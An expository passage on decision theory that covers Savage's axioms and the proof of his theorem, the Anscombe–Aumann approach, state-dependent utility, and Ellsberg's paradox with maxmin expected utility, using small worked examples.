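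- *P1, ordering.* The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive: f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. For example, someone who ranks the rain ticket above the wheel ticket, and the wheel ticket above a snow ticket, must rank the rain ticket above the snow ticket.
- *P2, the sure-thing principle.* If two acts give the same outcomes outside E, replacing these shared outcomes with others does not change the preference: fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEk ≽ gEk. For example, someone who prefers a ticket on horse A to one on horse B must also prefer a ticket on "A or C" to one on "B or C".
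- *P3, state independence.* The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event occurs: if E is not null, xEh ≽ yEh if and only if x ≽ y. For example, someone who prefers tea to milk must prefer getting tea if it rains to getting milk if it rains.
- *P4, independence from the prize.* The event on which the agent prefers to bet does not depend on the stakes: if x ≻ y and v ≻ w, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if vAw ≽ vBw. For example, someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow for a dollar must also do so for a penny.
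- *P5, non-triviality.* The agent prefers some outcome to another: x ≻ y for some x and y. Preferring tea to milk is enough.
- *P6, continuity in events.* If f ≻ g, then for any outcome x there are events E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which will occur, such that xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i. For example, someone who prefers the rain ticket to the wheel ticket must still do so if the rain ticket brings disaster on one particular sequence of coin tosses, provided the sequence is long enough.

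Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage knew that people vacillate. He considered a theory without completeness but conjectured that it would prove "a blind alley".

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would, and so concludes that he should buy it. Pawitan and Lee point out that this story compares only two acts, buying and not buying, while P2 relates two pairs of acts. In their horse race, the tickets on A and on B both lose if C wins, and the tickets on "A or C" and "B or C" both win. P2 requires an agent who prefers the ticket on A to the ticket on B to also prefer the ticket on "A or C" to the ticket on "B or C".

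Whether preferences satisfy P3 depends on how one describes outcomes, as in the earlier picnic hamper example. Savage imagines a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. The person prefers the bathing suit but would switch on learning that the picnic was far from water, which seems to violate P3. Savage replied that buying the racket is an act, and that the outcomes are experiences such as swimming with friends, or sitting on a beach with a racket while they swim.

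### The theorem and what it requires

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, state the theorem for acts with finitely many outcomes. Suppose that P6 holds. Then the agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P5 if and only if there are credences P and utilities u such that f ≽ g exactly when EU(f) ≥ EU(g), where

EU(f) = Σ P(f gives x)u(x),

and the credences allow one to divide any event in any proportion. The sum runs over outcomes because there must now be infinitely many states, and each may have a credence of zero. The credences are unique, and the utilities are unique up to a choice of unit and zero point. A seventh axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

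An agent can maximize expected utility and still violate P6. The agent with the two tickets does, with credences of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12 in its four states. It prefers a ticket that wins only in the 0.12 state to no ticket. But a prize in any one of the four states is at least as good as that ticket, so no division of the states is fine enough to satisfy P6. To fix this, Savage lets the states also describe a long series of coin tosses. The agent need not consider every sequence of tosses equally likely, as long as it considers each one unlikely enough.

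P1 is more demanding than it looks because it applies to every way of assigning outcomes to states. In *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, Schmeidler and Wakker (1990) give an example with three available options, four outcomes and eight states. The agent must rank all 4⁸ = 65,536 acts, although 65,533 of them are not available. Some may not even make sense. Fishburn mentions the outcome of carrying an umbrella on a sunny day, which some act would have to assign to a rainy state. A similar problem arose for the VNM theorem when a spin of the wheel had to deliver "prize won through rain", and Schmeidler and Wakker say that assuming all lotteries are available is "sometimes as heroic".

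They add that an agent need not construct the complete ranking to use the theorem. They describe a market vendor who can buy 50 portions of ice cream for $1 each and sell them for $2 each if the weather is nice. Otherwise, the vendor sells nothing and loses $50. A vendor who is convinced that the ranking is possible in principle can directly assess the probability p of nice weather, and order the ice cream if p·u($50) + (1 − p)·u(−$50) is greater than u($0).

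### How Savage's proof works

The proof begins by defining "more likely than" in terms of bets. Savage imagines a person holding a brown egg and a white egg, who wins a dollar if the egg they pick is good. The person gets two good eggs in exchange whatever happens, so only the dollar is at stake. If they pick the brown egg, they consider it more likely to be good than the white one. In general, A is at least as likely as B for an agent if xAy ≽ xBy, where x is better than y. P4 ensures that this ranking does not depend on the prizes. P2 ensures that adding the same further event to both sides does not change it, as with horse C.

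Ranking events by likelihood does not determine their probabilities. If we know only that an agent thinks rain more likely than no rain, its credence in rain could be 0.6 or 0.7. According to a note in the second edition of Savage's book, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that, with finitely many states, some rankings obey all the rules so far but fit no assignment of probabilities.

P6 solves both problems by allowing ever finer comparisons. Suppose the agent regards 100 events as equally likely and knows that exactly one of them will occur. If it considers rain more likely than 69 of them together but less likely than 71, its credence in rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71. A division into 1,000 events gives narrower bounds. The events need only be close enough in likelihood that no group of r events is more likely than any group of r + 1, and P6 guarantees such divisions of every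 size. As the divisions become finer, the bounds close in on a single number for each event, which is the agent's credence in it.

The next step shows that the agent is indifferent between any two acts with the same induced lottery. Suppose exactly one of the events A, B and C will occur, and the agent has equal credences in A and B. One act gives tea on A, coffee on B and milk on C. Another swaps the tea and the coffee. By P2, replacing the milk with coffee in both acts does not change the agent's preference between them. The acts are then bets on A and on B with the same prizes, tea for a win and coffee for a loss. Since the agent considers A and B equally likely, she is indifferent between the bets, and so also between the original acts. A series of such swaps can turn any act into any other with the same induced lottery. The VNM theorem has to assume this indifference by treating lotteries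 as the objects of choice, whereas here it follows from the axioms.

The agent's preferences between acts therefore determine its preferences between lotteries. Every lottery has an act that induces it, because the agent's credences let us divide events in any proportion. We must still show that the preferences between lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms. P1 gives completeness and transitivity, and P6 helps to establish continuity.

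Independence comes mainly from P2. Suppose the agent prefers act f to act g, and let D be an event that contains half the probability of every event on which f or g gives a particular outcome. By P2, the agent's preference between f and g within D does not depend on what it gets outside D. If the agent preferred g within D, it would also prefer g outside D, because each act gives every outcome with the same probability inside D as outside it. It would then prefer g overall. Indifference within D would also mean indifference overall. The agent must therefore prefer f within D, whatever it gets outside D. This is the independence axiom for equal mixtures with a third lottery, and Savage extends the argument to other proportions.

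The VNM theorem then supplies the utilities. Savage describes this part of his proof as von Neumann and Morgenstern's "in my own words". Each act has the expected utility of the lottery it induces, with the agent's credences as the probabilities.

### Recovering a probability and a utility

A small example shows how preferences determine both quantities. Take an agent who satisfies the axioms and prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. One of ten face-down cards has a star on it, and the agent does not mind which card it bets on. It therefore has a credence of 0.1 in each card. This figure comes from the agent's indifference and would be the same if a cheat had placed the star. Suppose the agent also treats the cards and the weather as unrelated, and states two preferences:

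| The agent is indifferent between | and | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tea if it rains, milk otherwise | tea if the star is on cards 1–7, milk otherwise | P(rain) = 0.7 |
| coffee for certain | tea if the star is on cards 1–4, milk otherwise | u(coffee) = 0.4 |

The utilities of tea and milk are again 1 and 0. In the first comparison, both bets have the same prizes, so the agent is indifferent only if rain is as likely as a star on one of seven cards. We can infer this without knowing how much better tea is than milk. The second comparison measures the utility of coffee against a bet whose probability is already known.

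The agent's two answers determine other preferences. An act that gives coffee if it rains and tea if it does not has expected utility 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. The agent must prefer an act that gives tea if the star is on cards 1–6 and milk otherwise, because that act has expected utility 0.6. If only cards 1–5 win tea, the expected utility is 0.5, and the agent must prefer the first act. An agent who chose differently would violate at least one axiom.

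Such preferences are hard to learn from actual choices in practice, because a choice between three options reveals only the best one. Savage gives the example of a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, a second choice between the shower and the beer would not reveal how he originally ranked them, because he now has the swim as well. W. Allen Wallis suggested asking the man to rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him whichever he ranked higher. This gives the man a reason to report his whole ranking honestly.

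### Credences plus the VNM rule

Savage's proof supports the participant in the online discussion who saw only one rule. The proof derives the agent's credences, uses them to turn acts into lotteries, and applies the VNM theorem, much as that participant described. Schmeidler and Wakker call that theorem "a major step" in the proof. On this account, a Bayesian maximizer is an agent who has credences and follows the VNM rule.

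The two theorems still differ in how they are justified. In this proof the VNM axioms are conclusions, and the assumptions include P3 and P4, which have no counterparts in the VNM theorem because it takes probabilities as given. A person could accept every VNM axiom for bets on wheels and still reject P4 for bets on the weather. The proof also does not show that an agent forms credences before preferences. The agent has preferences between acts from the start, and credences come first only in the order of the proof.

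### A proof that avoids the VNM theorem

Abdellaoui and Wakker consider the route through the VNM theorem "roundabout" and prove the result without it. They still derive credences from bets, but then measure utilities directly on acts. For each outcome between the best and the worst, they find an event such that the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a bet that gives the best outcome if the event occurs and the worst if it doesn't. The outcome's utility is then the agent's credence in that event. In the card example, the star being on cards 1–4 is such an event for coffee.

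They then replace outcomes within acts. For example, one act gives coffee if it rains and tea if it does not. Coffee has utility 0.4, so one can replace it with tea on 40 percent of the rain event (credence 0.28) and milk on the rest (credence 0.42). By the sure-thing principle, the replacement is equally good whatever the act gives if it does not rain. The new act gives tea with credence 0.28 + 0.3 = 0.58, which is the original act's expected utility. After similar replacements, all acts become bets with tea and milk as the prizes, and the agent prefers the bet that gives tea on the more likely event.

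The proof has to show that 40 percent is the right share within the rain event as well as overall. Abdellaoui and Wakker divide all the states into many small, equally likely events. The share of tea needed to replace coffee is the same in each because they are equally likely. Together, the replacements must match coffee for certain, so the common share must approach 40 percent as the division becomes finer. A collection of these small events can approximate any larger event, such as rain, as closely as one likes.

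This argument closely resembles the VNM proof, which also replaces each outcome with a bet on the best and worst outcomes, but it uses only acts. It does not require constructing lotteries or showing beforehand that the agent is indifferent between acts that induce the same lottery, because that indifference follows at the end.

It also covers agents to whom the VNM theorem does not apply. Suppose the only states are the six faces of a die, which the agent considers equally likely, and the only outcomes are a prize and nothing. An act can give the prize with credence 1/6 or 2/6 but not 1/12, so no act is an equal mixture of "prize on a six" and "nothing". The VNM theorem requires such mixtures. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with weaker conditions that this agent satisfies, although with finitely many states their version allows only two levels of utility.

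According to the theorem, preferences of a certain kind match some pair of credences and utilities. Different proofs derive the pair in different ways, so the theorem itself does not contain two stages. Fishburn describes a theory by Johann Pfanzagl that first derives a combined quantity for each event and outcome, and only later separates it into a credence and a utility. The description "credences plus the VNM rule" is still true, because whichever proof one uses, the agent ranks acts by the expected utility of their induced lotteries. But it describes the agent's preferences, and the order in which one proof derives credences and utilities is no reason to think that the Bayesian rule has the VNM rule as a component.

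### Credences without expected utility

A better reason to distinguish the two parts is that an agent can have definite credences and still not maximize expected utility. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) note that earlier derivations of subjective probability relied on independence or the sure-thing principle. These conditions reveal what the agent believes, but they also force its preferences between lotteries to follow expected utility. Machina and Schmeidler derive credences from preferences in a setting like Savage's, without known chances, and their derivation neither assumes nor implies that the agent maximizes expected utility.

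To see how this is possible, consider an agent who evaluates acts over tea, coffee and milk by the formula

V = ½ P(tea)² + ½ P(tea or coffee)².

Without the squares, this would be expected utility with tea at 1, coffee at 0.5 and milk at 0. The squares make the agent cautious, since they reduce the value of any outcome it is not sure to get. But the agent still has credences, and an observer could recover them from its bets by Savage's method, because for any two prizes the agent prefers to bet on the more likely event. The agent is also indifferent between acts that induce the same lottery, because V depends only on probabilities.

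However, the agent violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose it has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads and treats the coin and the ten cards as unrelated. If the coin lands heads, it can choose coffee or a bet that gives tea if the star is on one of cards 1–7 and milk otherwise. If the coin lands tails, it gets the same drink whichever it chooses.

| Drink on tails | V with coffee on heads | V with the card bet on heads |
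|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| Tea | 0.625 | 0.7225 |

The agent prefers coffee on heads to the card bet if tails brings milk, but prefers the card bet if tails brings tea. This reversal violates P2, because in each case both options bring the same drink on tails.

In Savage's theory, the sure-thing principle therefore helps give the agent's judgments of likelihood the structure of probabilities when it is applied to bets, and makes the agent average utilities when it is applied to acts with more outcomes. The agent with the squares has credences but does not average utilities, so having credences is not enough to make an agent an expected utility maximizer. An agent can also follow the VNM rule without the Bayesian one, like a gambler who averages utilities over spins of a wheel but has no credences about the weather.

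## Using known chances to measure an agent's own probabilities

Even a gambler who denies having any credence about the weather can say whether he would rather hold the rain ticket or the wheel ticket. In the online discussion, the first participant complained that the VNM theorem matters only in places like casinos because it is about objective probabilities. The second answered that one source of known chances is enough, because an agent can measure every other uncertainty against it, and proposed using comparisons like the one between the tickets to obtain credences from the theorem.

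### The argument from known chances

Suppose an agent prefers A to B. It is indifferent between a lottery that gives A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, and an act that gives A if X happens and B otherwise. The participant concluded that the agent's probability for X must be 0.6. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent knows the chances of some device, such as a fair wheel, and accepts them.
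2. Its preferences between lotteries on this device satisfy the VNM axioms.
3. It can compare bets on X with these lotteries, and for some chance q it finds "A with chance q, otherwise B" exactly as good as "A if X, otherwise B".
4. It values the bet on X at P(X)u(A) + (1 − P(X))u(B), with the same utilities for A and B as on the wheel.

By the second premise, the lottery is worth qu(A) + (1 − q)u(B). Setting the two values equal gives (q − P(X))(u(A) − u(B)) = 0. Since A is better than B, P(X) must equal q. We call q the *matching chance* of X.

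Matching an event to a known chance avoids a problem with de Finetti's bets for money, which understated John's credence of 0.5 because each extra dollar was worth less to him. If John instead chooses between winning $100 if the event happens and winning $100 on a wheel, he switches to the wheel once its chance of winning exceeds 0.5. Both bets have the same prizes, so the declining value of extra dollars doesn't affect his choice.

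The participant granted that this might be less satisfying philosophically than deriving probabilities from scratch. A more serious problem is that the fourth premise already contains the Bayesian formula. The first three premises only assign a number to each event. They do not guarantee that the number stays the same when the prizes change, that the numbers for X and not-X add up to 1, or that they predict choices between more complicated acts. The VNM theorem can treat "A if X, otherwise B" as one more outcome, like coffee, and 0.6 is then the utility of that outcome. To read 0.6 as a probability, one needs a reason to accept the fourth premise.

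### Acts that deliver lotteries

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann supplied such a reason in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963). They distinguished roulette lotteries, which have known chances, from horse lotteries, which pay according to an event such as a race. They combined the two by giving the winner of a bet on a horse a roulette ticket instead of cash. Such an act, which yields a lottery in each state, can be called a *two-stage act*. An ordinary act is the special case in which each lottery gives one outcome for certain.

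Anscombe and Aumann define an agent's probability for an event as the matching chance. A reader's summary of their paper, *A definition of subjective probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, restates this without requiring the agent to report exact indifference. The agent's probability for the event is the greatest lower bound of the values of q for which it would rather bet on the wheel than on the event. If the agent prefers the wheel at every chance above 0.7 and the rain ticket at every chance below it, its probability for rain is 0.7.

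Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, distinguish the original theory from the later version that many economists use, which comes from Fishburn (1970) and David Schmeidler (1989). The later version needs only one ranking, of two-stage acts, and it mixes these acts state by state:

(af + (1 − a)g)(s) = af(s) + (1 − a)g(s).

For example, suppose f gives tea if it rains and milk if it does not, while g gives coffee in any weather. An equal mixture of f and g gives a fifty-fifty lottery over tea and coffee if it rains, and one over milk and coffee if it does not. With this operation, two-stage acts form a mixture set, so the VNM axioms apply to them directly. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes the resulting four axioms as "merely analogues" of the VNM ones.

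### What the VNM axioms give

Write (L, M) for the two-stage act that gives lottery L if it rains and lottery M if it does not. If the agent's ranking of such acts satisfies the four axioms, the VNM theorem supplies a function U that represents the ranking and averages over mixtures:

U(af + (1 − a)g) = aU(f) + (1 − a)U(g).

Now compare two mixtures, both in equal parts. The first combines (L, M) with (milk, milk). The second combines (L, milk) with (milk, M). If it rains, each of them gives L or milk with equal probability. If it does not rain, each gives M or milk with equal probability. They are therefore the same act, and it follows that

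U(L, M) + U(milk, milk) = U(L, milk) + U(milk, M).

The zero point of U is arbitrary, so let U(milk, milk) = 0. The value of (L, M) is then the sum of one term that depends only on L and another that depends only on M. Call these terms u_rain(L) and u_dry(M). Each is an expected utility, because U averages over mixtures. The same argument works for any finite number of states, by mixing acts that each differ from milk in a single state, and gives

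U(f) = Σ u_s(f(s)).

Each state has its own utility function, and the formula contains no probabilities. Take an agent with these utilities, where getting nothing has utility 0 in both states:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ice cream | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The agent most prefers the act that gives an umbrella if it rains and ice cream if it does not, which has a total of 1.2. One observer might suppose that the agent considers rain and dry weather equally likely and that an umbrella in the rain has utility 1.2, since 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Another might suppose that the agent's credence in rain is 0.75 and that the umbrella has utility 0.8, since 0.75 × 0.8 is also 0.6. Similar adjustments to the other three utilities make the two accounts agree about every act. The agent satisfies all the VNM axioms for both wheels and bets on the weather, but its preferences still do not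 determine a credence in rain.

### Ranking lotteries alike in every state

The missing axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state. If the agent prefers L to M in one state, with the rest of the act fixed, it must have the same preference in every other state, except null states, where it does not care what it receives. The umbrella's owner violates this axiom by preferring the umbrella to ice cream only in the rain.

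The axiom applies to lotteries as well as outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk on both wet and dry days, but coffee's utility is 40 percent of the way from milk's to tea's on wet days and 60 percent of the way on dry days. The agent then prefers a fifty-fifty lottery over tea and milk to coffee on a wet day, but prefers coffee to the lottery on a dry day. This violates the axiom because the agent's ranking of lotteries depends on the state, even though the ranking of the drinks does not.

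If the axiom holds, the utilities in different states all represent the same ranking of lotteries. The VNM theorem makes utilities unique up to a unit and a zero point, and milk is already at zero in every state. The utilities can therefore differ only in their units. We can pick a single function u and write u_s = b_s u, where b_s is positive, or zero if s is null. For example:

| | Tea | Coffee | Milk |
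|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.4 | 0.56 | 0 |
| No rain | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |

Coffee has 40 percent of the utility of tea in both rows. Setting u(tea) = 1 and u(coffee) = 0.4 gives b_rain = 1.4 and b_dry = 0.6. Dividing both by their sum, 2, turns them into weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and leaves the ranking of acts unchanged. In general, dividing each b_s by the sum of all of them gives weights P(s) that add up to 1, and the agent ranks acts by

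Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f yields in s. The sum of the b_s cannot be zero as long as the agent prefers some act to another, which is the theory's last axiom.

This is the Bayesian formula, and it supplies the fourth premise of the forum argument. A bet that gives tea if it rains and milk otherwise has value P(rain). A lottery that gives tea with chance q has value q whatever the weather, so the matching chance of rain is P(rain), whichever prizes we use.

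Savage's P6 requires infinitely many states, but this theorem needs only finitely many because the wheel provides the fine divisions that Savage had to find among events. HET Website notes that this simplification makes the theorem somewhat less general. The theorem measures every credence against a chance, so it cannot explain how someone who knows no chances could have credences.

The derivation also shows how much the second participant's proposal adds to the VNM theorem. Extending the axioms to two-stage acts gives a sum over states. Writing each term of that sum as a credence times a utility that is the same in every state also requires the axiom that lotteries rank alike in every state.

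### Spinning the wheel before or after the race

In their original paper, Anscombe and Aumann derived this formula differently, by applying the VNM theorem twice. They first applied it to roulette lotteries, which gave a utility u. They then applied it to lotteries whose prizes are two-stage acts, which gave a utility u*. In the second case, the wheel spins before the race, and its result determines which bet on the race the agent holds.

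The VNM theorem alone does not restrict the utilities u* assigns to these bets. For example, a ticket that gives tea if it rains and a ticket that gives tea if it doesn't could both have a utility of 0.4. Anscombe and Aumann connected the two utilities with two further assumptions. The first, *monotonicity*, is that replacing the lottery in one state with a lottery the agent likes at least as much does not make the act worse. It uses a single ranking of lotteries for all states, so it serves the same purpose as the axiom in the later version. The second, *reversal of order*, is that the agent does not mind whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

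Suppose an act gives tea with chance 0.5 if it rains and 0.3 if it does not, and otherwise gives milk. The agent can get the same chances by spinning a hundred-sector wheel before the weather is known. Fifty sectors give a ticket for tea if it rains, thirty give a ticket for tea if it does not, and twenty give milk. The agent then gets tea on fifty sectors if it rains and on thirty if it does not. By reversal of order, the early spin is exactly as good as the original act.

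The VNM theorem applies to the early spin, because the spin's prizes are two tickets and a glass of milk. If the rain ticket has utility 0.7 and the dry ticket 0.3, the early spin is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44. The utilities of the two tickets thus serve as the agent's credences in rain and dry weather. In this example, the chances of tea in the two states add up to less than 1, leaving twenty sectors for milk. If they added up to more than 1, one could first lower them by mixing the act with milk.

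The same reasoning proves that the utilities of the two tickets must add up to 1. Suppose a fair coin decides which ticket the agent gets. The agent then has a 0.5 chance of tea whether or not it rains, so by reversal of order the coin toss has a utility of 0.5. By the VNM theorem, the toss's utility is also half the sum of the two tickets' utilities, so that sum is 1.

Reversal of order seems harmless when nothing depends on knowing the wheel's result early, but less so when the agent can use the information. Someone who learns in the morning that she holds the rain ticket might cancel a trip to be at home for the tea. The later version does not list reversal of order as an axiom, but its definition of mixing has a similar effect. It mixes acts state by state, so it has no separate way to represent a wheel that spins first.

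### When a prize is worth more in one state

The theorem states that P is unique, but this holds only if the agent's utilities are the same in every state. Consider a farmer with two states, a good harvest and a failed one, and two descriptions of her attitudes:

| Description | P(good) | P(failed) | Utility after a good harvest | Utility after a failed harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | u | u |
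| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.625u | 2.5u |

According to the second description, the farmer expects a good harvest, but any prize matters four times as much to her if the harvest fails. Credence times utility is 0.5u in each state under either description, since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. The two descriptions therefore assign the same value to every two-stage act, so we cannot tell which is correct from her choices between such acts.

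The axiom that lotteries rank alike in every state does not establish that prizes really matter equally to the farmer in both states, because she satisfies it under both descriptions. Multiplying all her utilities in one state by 2.5 makes the prizes there matter more without changing how she ranks lotteries over them. The axiom guarantees that some description has the same utility in both states, and the theorem selects that description.

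Matching chances have the same problem. The farmer is indifferent between a prize for a good harvest and the same prize on a wheel when the wheel's chance of winning is 0.5, even if her credence in a good harvest is 0.8. The method recovers her credence only if she values the prize equally in both states, which is the fourth premise of the forum argument. HET Website calls state-independent utility a hidden assumption of inferring beliefs from bets, citing the example of someone who bets on a horse because he likes its name.

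None of this matters to an observer who only wants to predict which of these acts the farmer will choose. But an insurer who wants to know her opinion of the harvest would be badly misled by the figure of 0.5. Which description is correct also matters for comparing the two rules, because the Bayesian rule uses the agent's own probabilities as weights. If the second description is correct, the P in the theorem ranks the farmer's options correctly but is not her degree of belief.

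Aumann raised this problem with Savage in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. The letter describes a man who loves his wife so much that his life would hardly be worth living without her. She needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He would rather bet on her survival, although he considers the two equally likely, because the money would mean little to him if she died. If it would mean nothing, the matching chance of her survival is 1, because the bet on it is then as good to him as $100 for certain.

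Savage replied later that month and conceded that the difficulties were real. He regarded his theory as a framework that some problems might have to be pushed into, even if this somewhat strained common sense. He proposed keeping outcomes separate from states, even when this required strange combinations. In Aumann's example, Savage was willing to imagine that the wife dies medically and yet returns to her husband in good health.

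The strangeness is hard to avoid. If "cash after a good harvest" and "cash after a failed harvest" were treated as different outcomes, as with the picnic hamper, the farmer would again have to rank impossible combinations, such as "cash after a failed harvest" in a state where the harvest is good. Someone who finds these combinations meaningless has no preferences about them for the derivation to use.

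Later theorists looked for additional evidence that would separate credences from utilities. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Edi Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind used the preferences an agent would have if the states had stated probabilities. One could ask the farmer to imagine that a good harvest and a failed one are equally likely. If money is worth four times as much to her after a failed harvest, her matching chance for a good harvest would then be 0.625/(0.625 + 2.5) = 0.2, from which an observer could infer the ratio of four. Since her actual matching chance is 0.5, her actual credence in a good harvest must be four times her credence in a failed one, or 0.8. However, the observer must rely on what she says about an imaginary situation, because no real choice of hers depends on it.

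Jacques Drèze studied cases in which agents can influence the state. A farmer who can protect her crop may want the wheel to spin early, so that she knows which bet she holds before deciding how hard to work. This preference violates reversal of order, but it provides evidence about her credences and utilities that would be unavailable if she could not influence the state.

### Matching chances that do not add up to one

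The farmer's matching chances, 0.5 for each kind of harvest, add up to 1. This is true of any agent with state-dependent utilities who satisfies the VNM axioms for two-stage acts, because the two matching chances are shares of the same total. But in experiments like Ellsberg's, which use urns with unknown contents, some people have matching chances that add up to less than 1, such as 0.4 for X and 0.4 for not-X. A difference in how much the prize matters between X and not-X cannot explain these preferences.

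One formula that produces these answers is

V = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.2 × (the smaller of a and b),

where a is the expected utility of the lottery the agent gets if X is true, and b is the expected utility of the one it gets if X is false. With the prize at 1 and nothing at 0, a bet on X has a = 1 and b = 0, so it is worth 0.4, and so is a bet on not-X. A lottery on the wheel has a = b, so V is just its ordinary expected utility. The agent therefore satisfies every VNM axiom on the wheel and has a matching chance for X, as the first three premises of the forum argument require. But it has no credence in X that would make the fourth premise true.

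For two-stage acts, the agent violates independence. The bet on X and the bet on not-X are each as good as a 0.4 chance of the prize on the wheel. Independence implies that an equal mixture of the two bets is also as good as a 0.4 chance. But the mixture gives a 0.5 chance of the prize whether X is true or false, so V is 0.5, and the agent prefers the mixture to either bet. Its preferences are still complete, transitive and continuous, and it ranks lotteries the same way in both states.

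In Anscombe and Aumann's original framework, a similar agent can keep independence and give up reversal of order. If a coin toss decides in advance which bet the agent will hold, the agent values the toss at 0.4, because either bet is worth 0.4 to it. If the coin lands after X is settled, the agent has a 0.5 chance of winning in each state and values the toss at 0.5.

Monet and Vergopoulos model an agent who always reasons as if the coin toss came first. For this agent, even a combined bet that wins on "heads and X" or "tails and not-X" is worth only 0.4. The agent thus rejects the assumption, common to the other versions, that two acts are equally good if they yield the same lottery in every state.

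They also review experiments that offered people combined bets of this kind, using a coin and an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler (2011) studied subjects who preferred betting on the coin to betting on a colour. About half of them were indifferent between the combined bet and a simple bet on a colour, although the combined bet wins with chance 0.5 whichever colour is drawn. Jörg Oechssler and colleagues (2019) varied the order of the toss and the draw, and only about a third of such subjects chose the combined bet, whatever the order. So for many people the mixture does not remove the ambiguity, although it does under the formula for V, and the stated order makes little difference. Some subjects may not have noticed that the coin makes the chance of winning 0.5.

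This affects how to measure matching chances in practice. Experimenters often ask a subject several questions and pay out on one of them at random. Suppose an agent who follows V must choose between X and a 0.45 chance on the wheel, then between not-X and a 0.45 chance on the wheel, and a coin decides which answer counts. Choosing the wheel both times gives a 0.45 chance of the prize. Choosing X and then not-X gives a 0.5 chance whether or not X is true, so the agent prefers it. The experimenter will conclude that both matching chances are above 0.45, when both are 0.4. Monet and Vergopoulos point out that an agent who reasons as if the coin came first has no reason to combine the two bets and will choose the wheel both times.

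## Preferences that obey one rule and break the other

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described simple bets on which many people make choices that no set of credences can explain. An agent who makes these choices breaks the Bayesian rule, even if they always follow the VNM rule when the chances are known.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and an agent can bet on its colour:

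| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The agent chooses between the first two bets, and then between the last two. The most common choices were "red" and "black or yellow", which have known chances of winning, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90.

No credences fit both choices. Let r, b and y be the agent's credences in red, black and yellow, and let the prize have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0. Preferring "red" to "black" requires r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. An agent who believes that a third of the balls are red would need a credence in black that is both below and above 1/3. Different utilities do not help, because there are only two outcomes and the agent prefers the prize. No credences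 fit the opposite choices either, which a few people make.

Both patterns of choice violate the sure-thing principle, because the preference reverses when the only change is what both bets pay for a yellow ball, which is nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second.

The choices also conflict with a weaker theory, that an agent always prefers to bet on the event it considers more likely. Even the agent that squared its probabilities has this preference, so it could not make these choices. Ellsberg concluded that one cannot infer even rough probabilities from such choices, although he found the choices deliberate and orderly.

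Savage had offered his axioms as norms that people would want to follow on reflection, so Ellsberg looked for people who still violated them after reflecting. He offered hypothetical bets to his seminar audiences and let them reconsider their choices. By his account, Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, while Howard Raiffa tended to violate them but felt guilty about it. Marschak and Dalkey, who had both worked on the independence axiom, violated Savage's axioms cheerfully. Savage also persisted in violating them when Ellsberg last tested him.

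### The lowest-expected-utility rule

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a rule that produces Ellsberg's choices. The agent has a set C of probability distributions over the states, instead of a single credence for each state. It calculates an act's expected utility under every distribution in the set and values the act at the lowest result:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s)u(f(s)).

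The agent then chooses the act with the highest V. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*. If C contains only one distribution, maxmin expected utility is the same as the Bayesian rule.

For Ellsberg's urn, suppose that C contains every distribution consistent with what the agent knows. In each, red has probability 1/3, black has some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − b.

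| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | any b |
| Black | b | 0 | b = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | b = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | any b |

The agent chooses "red" over "black" (1/3 against 0) and then "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). It can make both choices because the rule uses a different b for each bet. The rule evaluates "black" as if there were no black balls and "red or yellow" as if there were sixty. The agent does not believe either of these things. If it were sure there were no black balls, it would value "red or yellow" at 1.

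Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not require the set to include the most extreme distributions, as Halevy (2007) points out in *Ellsberg Revisited*. The agent makes the same choices even if b ranges only from 0.3 to 0.4, since "black" is then worth 0.3 and "red or yellow" is worth 0.6.

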